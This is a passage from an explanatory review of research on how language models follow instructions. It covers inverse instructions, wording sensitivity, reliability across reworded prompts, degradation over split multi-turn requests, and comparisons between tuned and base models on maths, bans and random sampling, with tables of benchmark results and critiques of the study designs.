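| Type of instruction | o3 (high) | Qwen3-235B Thinking | Qwen3-235B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write code without comments | 83% | 80% | 85% |
| Include deliberate errors in the text | 88% | 57% | 36% |
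| Avoid the usual formatting | 68% | 58% | 22% |
| Answer some questions wrongly on purpose | 79% | 58% | 22% |
| Notice that a question is flawed | 57% | 6% | 35% |
| All eight categories | 76% | 54% | 40% |

o3 had the best overall score of the 22 models. Qwen3-235B Instruct came fifth among the models ranked on IFEval but fifteenth on this test, so skill with ordinary constraints was again a poor guide. The researchers attribute the failures to habits from SFT, which reasoning can help a model to override. The two Qwen models may differ in other ways, but a single ByteDance model also did best with its reasoning switched on and worst with it switched off. None of this isolates SFT as the cause, since all of these assistants had been through later training stages too.

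The flawed questions are a doubtful measure of instruction following because models earn credit for a correction the user never asked for. One question asks how many televisions two workshops make in 20 days if one makes 36 a day and the other makes 40. The answer is 1,520, but the options run from 1,516 to 1,519. A model earns credit for pointing this out and loses it for choosing the nearest option. The thinking version of Qwen3-235B did much worse on these questions than the version that answers directly, so more reasoning does not always help.

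In July 2026 Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, measured how size affects resistance to such instructions. They used five instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 models with between 0.8 and 27 billion parameters. Each model first did a task normally and then received an instruction that changed the goal. It had to choose a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, report the opposite of a text's sentiment, or give twice the answer to a maths problem. The researchers tried three wordings of each instruction and calculated a failure rate:

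Failure rate = (questions answered correctly under both instructions) / (questions answered correctly under the normal instruction)

Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 problems without any added instruction. If it is then told to double each answer but still gives the original answer to 60 of those 80, the failure rate is 75%. The other 20 problems are excluded so that failing at the task isn't counted as ignoring the instruction.

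| Parameters | Choose a wrong option (school reading test) | Report the opposite sentiment (film reviews) | Double the answer (MultiArith) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 96% | 94% | 61% |
| 2 billion | 98% | 84% | 22% |
| 4 billion | 81% | 37% | 20% |
| 9 billion | 25% | 50% | 5% |
| 27 billion | 4% | 9% | 18% |

The two smallest models nearly always gave the correct option when told to give a wrong one, so they were evidently still doing the usual task. The largest model mostly complied, although it did worse than the 9-billion-parameter model on MultiArith. The results for the medium-sized models are less certain. A model choosing at random would pick the correct option 25% of the time, so the fourth row is not evidence that the 9-billion-parameter model was avoiding the correct option. On the film reviews, that model's failure rate had a standard deviation of 37 percentage points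 across the three wordings. The first two figures for MultiArith are also uncertain, because the smallest models normally solved fewer than 20 of its 180 problems.

Farajidizaji and Raina switched off Qwen's reasoning mode, took the multiple-choice and sentiment answers from the first token, and told the models not to explain their maths. To choose a wrong option on purpose, a model had to work out the right one and reject it in a single step. Small models may fail because they can't combine these two operations, and writing out the reasoning might help.

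Some assistants also fail on changes that don't conflict with any obvious habit. In *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, presented in April 2026, Lim and Lim tested 20 instruction-tuned models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. The models had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and most dated from 2023 to 2025. Lim and Lim call an instruction "atomic" if it is simple and complete in itself, such as "Respond with only the letter". They labelled the four options with numbers, letters or Roman numerals and changed nothing else.

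Average accuracy was 63.1% when the answer labels were numbers, 42.2% when they were letters and 32.6% when they were Roman numerals. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 80.6% with numbers to 8.4% with Roman numerals. On a harder version of the exam, the models gave a permitted label 99% of the time with numbers but only 51% of the time with letters. Many replied with a number after being told to use a letter. Adding three worked examples to the prompt did not significantly improve the results.

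Rarity in training is a poor explanation for these results, because multiple-choice tests usually label their options with letters. Scoring may explain part of them, because Lim and Lim accepted only exact matches and counted a correct letter followed by other text as wrong. A 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 model scored 63.6% with numbers and zero with letters. It almost never gave a bare number in place of the letter, so it probably added words that the scoring rejected. Adding words still violates the instruction to give "only the letter", but it is a much less serious failure than not knowing which option the letter stood for. Lim and Lim also ran the models in a compressed 4-bit form and tested the 70-billion-parameter ones on only 5% of the questions.

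Label style made little difference to some models. OLMo 2 32B scored between 71.1% and 72.3% with all three styles, and Qwen2.5 32B varied by just over one percentage point. Lim and Lim also tested the base versions of five models on the harder exam, with and without worked examples. Tuning raised average accuracy in nine of the ten comparisons but narrowed the gap between label styles in only five, so it did not reliably teach these models to disregard label style.

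In another experiment, they gave the options labels but no text, and marked a model wrong if it declined to choose. *Inverse IFEval* gives a model credit for objecting to a faulty set of options. An assistant that always treats broken questions the same way would therefore do well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

### Are the constraints too contrived to matter?

Hardly anyone needs a summary in alphabetical order or an answer made of palindromes. Pyatkin and colleagues limited IFBench to constraints that a program can check, and they accept that these "might sometimes seem unnatural or contrived". They add that many constraints real users set have no answer that is easy to verify.

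Zhang and colleagues defend their odd instructions by comparing them with IQ tests, which measure something general even though nobody meets their puzzles in daily life. The comparison is fair only if scores on the odd instructions predict performance on ordinary ones, as IQ scores predict results at school. The evidence so far is not encouraging, since a small model in the LIFT experiment improved greatly on IFBench but not at all on requests written by people.

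One advantage of an odd constraint is that a model is unlikely to have been trained on it. This advantage shrinks once the constraint is published, because developers can then train on it or on similar ones, so IFBench was a better test of generalisation in July 2025 than it is now.

Ai2 argues that IFBench is closer to real use than it looks, because its requests come from real conversations and users often ask for several things at once. Missing one of them can ruin the answer. But a developer who wants to know how an assistant will do in a particular service needs realistic constraints as well as realistic requests. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, published in September 2026, criticises the prompts of IFEval and IFBench as artificial, mostly English and unrepresentative of deployed systems. It describes a company's attempt to build a test from its own users' requests, using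 a language model to extract the constraints and then generating a program to check each one.

The resulting 1,000 prompts contain far more rules about structured data, such as which fields a record must have and what range of values each may take. Breaking one of these rules can stop the next program from working, whereas a reader may barely notice a summary that is slightly over its word limit. But only about a third of the sampled requests yielded constraints that passed the checks, so even this test leaves out most of what the company's users asked for.

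## Do assistants stay reliable when a request is reworded or split up?

An assistant can also fail on a familiar kind of constraint after a small change to the prompt. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-8B the same writing tasks with many different word limits. Changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could make the model fail many tasks it had passed, even though any response that met the first limit would also meet the second.

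### Ten versions of each prompt

To measure this, Dong and colleagues built IFEval++, published in December 2025, from the 541 prompts of IFEval. They kept each original and used a language model to write nine variants, three of each kind. One original asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about sleeping well, and its variants include:

- **A rewording**, which makes the same request in different words.
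- **A harmless extra constraint**, such as a blank line between paragraphs. The checking program ignores the addition and tests only the original constraint.
- **A changed number or task**, such as "around 450 words". If a constraint has no number to change, the task changes instead.

The main score, reliable@10, is the share of the 541 sets in which the model passes all ten prompts.

GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts but 78.4% of the sets, a relative fall of 18.3%, which was the smallest among 46 finished assistants. Qwen3-0.6B had the largest fall, 61.8%, from 58.0% to 22.2%.

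Such scores fall partly because passing all ten prompts is harder than passing one. If GPT-5 had a 4.1% chance of failing each prompt, independently of the others, it would pass all ten in 0.959¹⁰, or about 66%, of the sets. If it always failed on the same requests however they were worded, its score would stay at 95.9%. The actual score lies between the two, so the failures cluster on certain requests. They also depend on the version, since GPT-5 passed the original but failed at least one variant in 17.5% of the sets.

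The comparison with 66% does not show why a variant failed. The new wording could be the cause, but "around 450 words" is also a harder target than "at least 400". The 61.8% fall is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Qwen3-0.6B would have passed only 0.4% of the sets if its failures had been independent.

Rewording a prompt reduced GPT-5's reliability less than other changes did. The model passed every version in 90.4% of the sets when these contained only the original and its three rewordings, compared with 88.7% for changed numbers or tasks and 86.5% for extra constraints. Dong and colleagues also gave models the same prompt ten times with random sampling. Llama 3.3 70B passed all ten attempts on 85.6% of the prompts, but when it was given ten different versions instead, it passed all ten only 71.0% of the time. Its inconsistency therefore comes partly from chance and partly from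 the differences between versions.

Models follow some constraints much less consistently than others. When asked to write entirely in capitals, six leading models complied 79.7% of the time on average, but they complied with all ten versions of the request in only 38.7% of the sets. When asked to add a title, they complied 99.1% of the time, and with all ten versions in 96.0% of the sets.

### Sampling, retraining and other remedies

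The most effective remedy was to generate several responses and keep one that passes the check. A model that passes a prompt 85% of the time would pass ten in a row about 20% of the time. With three independent attempts per prompt, it would have a 99.7% chance (1 − 0.15³) of passing a given prompt at least once, and a 97% chance of doing so for all ten. Real gains are smaller because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, but Qwen3-4B with three attempts still overtook Llama 3.3 70B with one. The benefit levelled off at about twelve attempts. This method works only for requirements that a program can check.

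Training helped when the examples resembled the test. Dong and colleagues applied supervised fine-tuning to Qwen2.5-7B, which started with a reliable@10 of 34.8%. Training on Alpaca's general requests slightly lowered the score, while training on further variants of IFEval's prompts raised it above 45%. The researchers removed only exact matches with the test prompts from the training data, so the gain may not extend to other requests.

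Longer reasoning usually helped, especially for GPT-5-mini, but it made Qwen3-32B less reliable. A general reminder to follow instructions did not help. The stated confidence of two small Qwen models predicted their failures barely better than guessing. A probe of their internal states did better. Given one prompt the model would follow and one it would not, the probe ranked them correctly about 76% of the time.

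### Different ways to ask for eight words

IFEval++ mixes changes of wording with changes of difficulty. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) isolates the effect of wording. The researchers wrote 100 short factual requests, each requiring an answer of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and expressed that requirement in six ways. The table gives the average for eleven assistants, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers left two Gemini models out of the main analysis because both scored close to zero in this set-up.

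| Wording, for a length of eight words | Responses with the exact length |
|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly eight words." | 49.5% |
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly eight words." | 50.1% |
| "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly eight words." | 46.9% |
| "Never use more or fewer than eight words." | 40.8% |
| "Do not use more or fewer than eight words." | 39.0% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than eight." | 28.9% |

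Performance was 20.5 percentage points lower with the last wording than with the first. In a second set of wordings, "Use no word count except eight" lowered performance by 30.5 points.

The second and third rows are also worded negatively but did little harm, so negative wording alone does not seem to explain the drop. Zhan and colleagues therefore tested two positive wordings on nine of the models. The plain instruction scored 54.9%. A longer version scored 48.2%, and one that put the number at the end of a longer sentence scored 36.7%, only 2.9 points above "Avoid using any number of words other than eight". Length and position can therefore lower the score nearly as much as the worst wording in the table. The experiment did not vary each property separately, so it does not show exactly how much each contributes.

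All five human judges agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than eight words" requires exactly eight words, yet the models scored 12.2 points lower with this wording. Human misunderstanding therefore does not explain the drop either.

The effect also depends on the constraint. A looser requirement of 8 to 12 words reduced the loss from "avoid" wording to 8.8 points. When models had to use a certain keyword exactly once, "avoid" wording lowered scores by 33.2 points, mostly because models left the word out. But for JSON, a strict data format, "avoid" wording did best, with 20.6% against 13.1% for the plain instruction. A developer therefore can't fix the problem by always choosing positive wording.

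The wording of an instruction can change which model ranks first. Claude Opus 4.8 came first with the plain instruction but fifth with "Use no word count except eight", where Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first. The answers were short and GPT-5.5 ran with reasoning off, so the effect may be smaller in assistants that reason before they answer.

### Requests spread over several messages

People often leave out details at first and add them later. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how this affects answers by splitting complete requests into pieces. One of their maths problems asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add his opponent, how fast he makes snowballs, how many he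 needs and finally the melting. The answer seems to be three hours until the last message, which raises it to five.

The researchers split 600 requests of six types: writing Python functions, querying databases, issuing commands to software tools, solving school maths problems, captioning tables and summarising sets of documents. A language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. Each assistant received the request in three forms:

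- the complete original in one message
- all the pieces as a list in one message
- the pieces spread over several messages

The list controls for the rewording. If an assistant does well when the pieces of a request come in one list but badly when they come in separate messages, the cause cannot be information lost when the researchers split up the request.

The study tested fifteen assistants, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, in over 200,000 simulated conversations. On average, they kept 95.1% of their original performance when the pieces of a request came together in a list, but lost 39% when the pieces came in separate messages. Strong models lost about as large a share as weak ones, and the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did no better than the rest. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, performance fell even when the request came in only two pieces.

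Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times and attributed the drop in performance to changes in aptitude and unreliability. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of the ten scores, which estimates the model's performance in good runs. Unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Splitting a complete request across several messages lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%. They concluded that the models had mostly become less reliable and had lost little ability.

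This conclusion depends partly on the definitions. Four of the six tasks have only two possible scores, 0 for wrong and 100 for correct. Suppose a model solves a problem in all ten runs when it gets the complete request, but in only six of ten when the request is split. Its aptitude is 100 in both cases, while its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. Aptitude falls only when success becomes very rare. The result shows that the models could often still solve the split problems, which matters to a user who can try again, but it doesn't show that random variation caused the failures. Making GPT-4o's choice of tokens as predictable as possible reduced its unreliability on complete requests from 17.8 points to 2.8, but its unreliability on split requests was still about 30 points.

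### Earlier replies or misunderstood intentions?

Laban and colleagues blame the assistant's early replies. The assistants they tested often proposed a full answer before they had all the details, filled the gaps with guesses and then relied too heavily on that answer. They also wrote long replies, which added more guesses, and gave too little weight to messages in the middle of the conversation.

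GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini translated a German document no worse when it arrived two sentences at a time, an exception that supports this account. New sentences don't change the correct translation of earlier ones, so the models had little to revise, whereas learning that the snowballs melt changes the whole answer.

Repeating the details helped, but not completely. The table shows average scores on the code, database, tool and maths tasks.

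| How the assistant received the request | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete original | 86.8% | 93.0% |
| List in one message | 84.4% | 90.9% |
| Several messages | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| Several messages, each repeating all earlier details | 61.8% | 65.3% |
| Several messages, then one that repeats everything | 66.5% | 76.6% |

The last row is strong evidence that the earlier conversation lowers performance. The final message contains the same details as the list, yet GPT-4o scored 14 points lower than it did with the list alone. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) tested the effect of the assistant's replies more directly by deleting them and keeping the user's messages. Performance on split maths problems partly recovered, and in the failed conversations the model's earlier replies had often confused it. Laban and colleagues advise users to ask the assistant for a summary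 of everything they have requested and paste it into a new conversation.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, replied in February 2026 that the main problem is a mismatch between what the user means and what the model infers. Write C for the conversation, I for a possible intention and R for a response. They divide the model's performance into two parts:

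P(R | C) = sum over all I of P(R | I) × P(I | C)

The first factor is how well the model carries out a given intention, and the second is how well it infers the intention from the conversation. For example, a model might understand only 60% of split requests and solve 95% of those. If it always fails on the rest, it solves 57% of all split requests.

On this view, the assistant's early guess at what a typical user would want is a reasonable response to preference training, which rewards helpful answers and often penalises evasive ones. Liu and colleagues argue that larger models or better training cannot solve the problem alone, because the user has left out information the model needs. They did not test this claim by varying the preference training.

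The remedy is a second language model, called a mediator, which rewrites the conversation as one complete request for the assistant. The mediator follows a short list of rules that another model derived by comparing failed conversations with complete versions of the same requests. The table gives averages for the same four types of task. The experimenters put the pieces of each request in a logical order, which rules out a jumbled order as the cause of the drop.

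| Assistant | Complete request | Several messages | Several messages with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 86.9% | 53.6% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1% | 48.5% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning) | 94.7% | 60.8% | 81.9% |

The mediator recovered more than half of each loss, so the assistants evidently kept much of their ability. The mediator did more than shorten the conversation, since an ordinary summary raised GPT-4o mini's score by only about one point.

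But the mediator's success weakens the claim that training can't solve the problem because information is missing. By the end of a full simulated conversation, the user has supplied every detail, and the mediator is a language model that receives the same text as the assistant. If the mediator can reconstruct the request with a few rules, an assistant could presumably learn to do so. One of those rules is to take details from the user's messages and ignore the AI's replies, which is consistent with Laban and colleagues' explanation. The two explanations are compatible, because a wrong guess about the user's intention becomes part of the conversation and can mislead the model later.

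### Results on newer models

The problem has become smaller in some tests but has not disappeared. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated its six tasks in early 2026 on GPT-5 and later models, and the average loss fell from 39% to 33%. The real improvement may be smaller, because The Decoder describes the new loss as relative to listing all parts of the request in one message, and the original loss was about 36% on that basis.

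Some of the newer models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. But Liu and colleagues saw GPT-5.2 fall from 83.2% to 39.4% on Python, so the size of the loss can vary greatly between models and experiments. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (September 2026) also found losses in all five of its models, with relatively large ones for tool commands and database queries. The models that did best on complete requests were not always those that lost least.

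In another September study, one of ten models kept nearly all its performance when questions were split up. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) tested systems that search a collection of documents and give the results to a language model. The study split 750 questions that require several facts, such as a question about a film identified only through one of its actors, and ran 1.5 million simulated conversations. It measured performance with F1, which scores how far the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one, from 0 to 100.

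The average loss was 11.7% when the search used all the user's messages and 16.3% when it used only the latest. With the first method, Gemma 4 31B lost 0.7 points, although its results varied nearly twice as much from run to run. Llama 3.3 70B scored 5.1 points above Gemma on complete questions but about the same on split ones. OpenAI's 5.6 Luna had the highest score in both forms but lost 5.4 points.

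Much of the loss in this study came from rewording. When the search used all the user's messages, turning the question into a list lowered the average score across seven search methods by 5.8 points. Spreading the list over several messages raised it by 0.6. A keyword search found 45.6% of the needed passages with the original question but 18.6% with the list. Spreading the list out led to more searches, which found some of the missing passages.

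The models also had trouble combining the passages they retrieved. Even when they retrieved every needed passage for both forms of a question, they scored 11.6 points lower on the split form. The real gap is probably larger, because the scoring counts the best answer in a conversation and the split form allows more attempts.

Handa and Azad tested short factual answers, while Laban and colleagues tested code, calculations and longer texts, so the smaller losses here are not evidence that models have improved since 2025. The latest of these experiments on split requests dates from September 2026, so none covers assistants released since then.

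Simulated users are also more orderly than real ones, who may change their minds or never supply a missing detail, so Laban and colleagues expect larger losses in practice. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' medical questions and follow-ups. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, while GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. The follow-up questions were not also tested in a self-contained form, so it is unclear how much of each drop came from the conversation and how much from the difficulty of the later questions.

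## When does a tuned model do worse than its base model?

Comparing a tuned model with its base model helps show whether instruction tuning caused a low score, because both went through the same pre-training. If the base model also fails, tuning probably isn't the cause, and the model may never have had the ability it needed. If the base model succeeds, either post-training did some damage or the researchers tested the two models differently.

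### Making the comparison fair

It is hard to test a tuned model and its base model in the same way. The tuned model is trained on prompts in a chat template, which the base model may never have seen. The base model often needs a few worked examples in the prompt before it answers at all, while the tuned model can answer from the question alone. Researchers also have to extract the final answer differently, since the base model may write another question after its answer and the tuned model may surround its answer with pleasantries.

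Each of these choices can change the scores. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tested six models on the same maths questions with and without a chat template, and all six did worse with it. But in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), a suitable template made Llama and DeepSeek base models better at answering questions. *The Impact of Demonstrations on Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2024) notes that chat models' wordy replies make automatic scoring harder when the prompt has no worked examples.

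In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) used 120 pairs of base and tuned models to predict 10,050 choices that people made in bargaining and other games with several rounds. With each model in its usual format, the base model predicted better in 213 comparisons and the tuned model in 22. To check whether the chat template caused this difference, they also tested both models in the same format. The base model still predicted better about five times as often as the tuned model, whether both received plain text or the chat template, so the template can't explain most of the base models' lead.

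Tuned models did better on single-round games and lotteries. Shapira and colleagues think tuning shifts predictions towards how people should act, which is a poor guide to what players do once they start to retaliate or return favours.

### Maths with and without worked examples

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, January 2026) compared eight base models with their tuned versions. The models had between 0.6 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Each model had 20 attempts at every problem and scored a point if any attempt was right. The table gives results for four of the pairs on GSM8K, a set of school maths questions.

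| Model | Base, no examples | Tuned, no examples | Base, eight examples | Tuned, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 56.7% | 61.9% | 73.9% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.7% | 67.9% | 93.0% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.8% | 58.2% | 95.4% | 91.5% |
| Kimi K2 (1 trillion) | 98.9% | 67.6% | 97.9% | 95.8% |

Without worked examples, the base model scored higher in seven of the eight pairs, by as much as 32.67 percentage points for Llama 3 70B. With eight examples, the base and tuned models each led in four pairs, and most of the gaps were under 4 points. Munjal and colleagues take this as a sign that tuned models rely on particular prompting patterns rather than their own reasoning.

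The design doesn't support that reading, because the 20 attempts were not equivalent. Each base model began its attempts with 20 different opening tokens, which produced varied solutions. The tuned models sampled at a temperature of 0.05, which is so low that a model writes nearly the same response every time. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. Its chance of at least one success would be 98.8% over 20 independent attempts, but still 20% over 20 copies of the same attempt.

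The tuned models also had to put their whole response, including the reasoning, into JSON, while the base models wrote freely and a small language model extracted their answers. Requiring JSON can lower accuracy. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that the tuned Llama 3 8B solved 75.1% of GSM8K problems in plain text but 48.9% when it had to fill in a set JSON layout. About 23% of its JSON responses had parsing errors, so formatting mistakes may explain part of the drop.

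JSON probably doesn't account for the whole gap. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six open-weight tuned models on maths, science and logic. Merely asking for a structured format lowered their average accuracy by 0.9 to 6.6 points. Most of the loss disappeared when a model answered first and formatted afterwards. Three recent closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost nothing on average. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

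The tuned Llama 3 70B solved 58.2% of GSM8K problems here with 20 attempts, while Tam and colleagues measured 75.1% for the tuned 8B model without repeated attempts. The larger model is very unlikely to be that much worse at school maths, which suggests that the set-up as a whole lowered the tuned models' scores considerably.

The researchers also used MedCalc, a test of about 1,000 medical calculations such as dosages and risk scores. Without worked examples, the base model scored higher in six of the eight pairs, including Llama 3 70B (51.7% against 44.9%) and Kimi K2 (76.2% against 70.1%). A worked example did not close the gap this time, and Llama 3 70B's base version increased its lead to 19 points. But the attempts were as unequal as before, and the base versions of two unrelated models, SmolLM 3B and Llama 3 3B, have identical scores in six of the seven categories, which suggests an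 error.

The tuned Kimi K2 fell from 94.2% to 76.3% when competition maths problems were altered so that familiar solution methods no longer worked, and the tuned Llama 3 70B fell from 59.8% to 22.2%. Munjal and colleagues report these scores only for tuned models, so the base models may have fallen just as far. The size of the fall also depends on the grading program, as Qwen3 14B lost 38 points with one program and 16 with another.

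Munjal and colleagues say they make no causal claims about tuning, and they leave equal sampling for later work. But their results show that a large base model can solve nearly all of GSM8K in 20 varied attempts, which fits the view that much of this ability comes from pre-training.

### Short answers after a trivial ban

Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues report a clearer case of damage in *One Token Away from Collapse* (April 2026). They took 40 ordinary questions, such as how vaccines work, and added a small restriction such as "Do not use any commas in your response." Other restrictions banned colons, lists or the word "the". GPT-4o compared each model's restricted and unrestricted responses to the same question and rated both out of 10 for how thoroughly they covered the subject.

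| Model | Tuned, no ban | Tuned, with ban | Base, no ban | Base, with ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.9 | 6.6 | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.0 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.3 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 5.3 |

The tuned models' ratings fell by 26%, 48% and 17%. The base models' ratings changed by −8%, +7% and −11%, which Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues describe as small and inconsistent.

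The base models, however, started with much lower ratings, which had less room to fall. Even with a ban, the tuned Llama and Mistral models scored higher than their base versions did without one, and only the tuned Qwen model scored lower. These ratings come from separate comparisons and are only roughly comparable, but the bans seem mostly to have removed an advantage gained from tuning.

Some bans also hurt the base models. Banning "the" lowered the ratings of the Llama and Mistral base models by 23% and 24%, about as much as it lowered those of the tuned versions. The researchers also don't report how often the base models followed the bans. The tuned Llama and Qwen models did so about 95% of the time, but if a base model ignored a ban, its ratings would not be expected to fall.

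The tuned models do lose content when their responses are restricted. Ten people with scientific training, who did not know which responses were restricted, also rated the restricted ones as much less thorough. A comparison of factual claims is less convincing. Restricted responses contained only half of the claims in the unrestricted ones, but two unrestricted responses to the same question would presumably differ too. When Mistral had to avoid lists, its responses were slightly longer than its unrestricted ones but contained only 59% of the original claims.

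The researchers tested whether the models could write full answers under a ban by having them answer freely and then rewrite the answer without commas or without "the". Qwen's unrestricted answer about vaccines had 402 words. It wrote only 55 words when "the" was banned from the start, but its rewritten version had 323. Over ten questions, Llama's answers kept 49% of their unrestricted length when the ban applied from the start and 96% when the model wrote freely first and then rewrote. The share rose from 52% to 91% for Mistral and from 13% to 59% for Qwen.

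The models therefore had most of the ability they needed. But the rewriting prompt also included an instruction to stay comprehensive, which the original prompt lacked, so part of the recovery may come from that instruction.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues argue that a tuned model's internal state already commits it to a short response before it generates the first word. They trained probes to predict response length from the model's internal state at the end of the prompt. They measured the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average length, and negative for predictions worse than that. The best probes reached 0.51 for the tuned Mistral model, 0.75 for Llama and 0.93 for Qwen. For the Llama and Qwen base models, R² was negative.

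These results are weaker evidence of planning than they seem. The probes' data included each question with and without a ban, so a probe could do well just by detecting the ban. This would be especially easy with Qwen, whose answers shrank the most. The base models' answer lengths may have depended little on the ban, and their probes were trained on only 30 samples instead of 120.

The effect also occurs in models that are larger or closed. Ratings fell by 31% for GPT-4o mini and 35% for Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o mini's average response also shrank from 472 words to 216. OpenAI has not released GPT-4o mini's base version, so these tests can't show how much of its drop in ratings comes from tuning.

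More realistic instructions had similar effects. Telling Qwen not to open with phrases such as "Certainly!" cut its average response from 448 words to 113. A developer might easily miss this, because a judge that rated Llama's responses one at a time found an average drop of only 3.5%, but a drop of 23.4% when it compared both versions.

### Describing a distribution but failing to sample from it

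Some tasks need varied answers. A researcher simulating a survey, for instance, might ask a model the same question many times and count the replies. If 70% of people would answer A and 30% B, the model should answer A about 70% of the time.

Jang, Kim and Lee (*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, July 2026) gave GPT-4o these proportions and asked for one answer at a time. It answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the proportions, it answered B every time.

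They measured such errors by total variation distance. Write P(x) for the share of the model's answers that are x, and Q(x) for the share requested:

TV(P, Q) = ½ × [sum over all x of |P(x) − Q(x)|]

The distance is 0 if the shares match exactly and 1 if the two distributions have no answer in common. For GPT-4o it was ½ × (|1 − 0.7| + |0 − 0.3|) = 0.3.

The researchers then compared three base models with their tuned versions on five distributions, including a fair coin and five equally likely numbers. For the five numbers, even a perfect sampler would by chance be a distance of about 0.06 from the target distribution after 200 calls.

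| Model | Base, five numbers | Tuned, five numbers | Base, mean of all five tasks | Tuned, mean of all five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models were not good samplers either, but tuning made all three worse on average. However, the tuned Llama did better than its base version on the 70/30 task.

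The base models had three worked examples in their prompts and the tuned models had none, so the prompt could have caused the difference. To check this, the researchers changed the base model's parameters to the tuned model's in four equal steps and gave every model the same prompt with examples. Qwen's mean distance rose steadily from 0.20 for the base model to 0.46 for the fully tuned one. The prompt therefore explains only a small part of the gap.

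In OLMo 2, the distance rose at every stage of post-training, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after RLVR. Further pre-training on code did not raise it in Qwen, so extra training alone is not the cause.

GPT-4o did far better when it described a distribution in a single response. Its mean distance was 0.03 when it listed 20 answers or stated the probabilities, compared with 0.52 when it gave one answer per call. The contrast is less impressive than it sounds, because the prompt stated the proportions and the model only had to repeat them in a single response.

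Real opinion surveys are a better test because the model has to estimate the proportions itself. On 100 survey questions, the distance between GPT-4o's direct estimates and the true results was 0.22. When it answered as 100 simulated people with different backgrounds, the distance was 0.46. A developer who needs random answers can ask the model for the probabilities and sample from them with an ordinary program.

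West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, found a similar loss in games that reward unpredictability. In one game, the model chose a hiding place, and an opponent that knew the model's probabilities searched the most likely spot. Hiding at random would win roughly 85% of rounds. The Llama 3.1 70B base model won 75.5%, a version with SFT alone won 53.1%, and Meta's tuned version won 31.0%.

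### Does tuning make models too narrow?

In all three cases, the tuned models did much better with a different prompt. The changes were adding worked examples, asking for a free draft first, and asking for a description of the distribution. The models still had most of the ability, as comparisons of their internals would also suggest, but the original prompt did not elicit it.

One plausible cause is that tuning concentrates probability on one kind of response. Developers reward the best single answer to each prompt, and if A is right 70% of the time, the best single answer is always A. In the experiment with Qwen's parameters, the average probability of the model's most likely answer rose from 0.59 to 0.85. This narrowing can also harm calibration.

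It might also explain the results with bans, if tuned models have learned one detailed style of answer and have no equally detailed alternative when a ban rules that style out. The maths results don't require this explanation, because unequal sampling and formatting could account for much of the gap.

The evidence from larger and newer models is limited. The base-model comparisons for the bans and the five distributions used only 2024 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. West and Potts tested models with up to 70 billion parameters, the largest also from 2024. The maths study included much larger models from 2025 but had the weakest design.

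Developers of the leading closed assistants rarely release the base versions, so outsiders can test only the tuned ones. Jang and colleagues asked several of these for a random number from 1 to 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in all 200 calls, while GPT-5.4's most common answer, 73, made up only 11% of its answers. On the five distributions, GPT-5.4 had a mean distance of 0.29, compared with 0.52 for GPT-4o, but it still missed three of the five by more than 0.2.

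## Why do assistants state false things confidently?

An assistant that puts nearly all the probability on a wrong answer states it as firmly as it would state a fact. A fluent statement that is false, or has no support in its sources, is called a hallucination.

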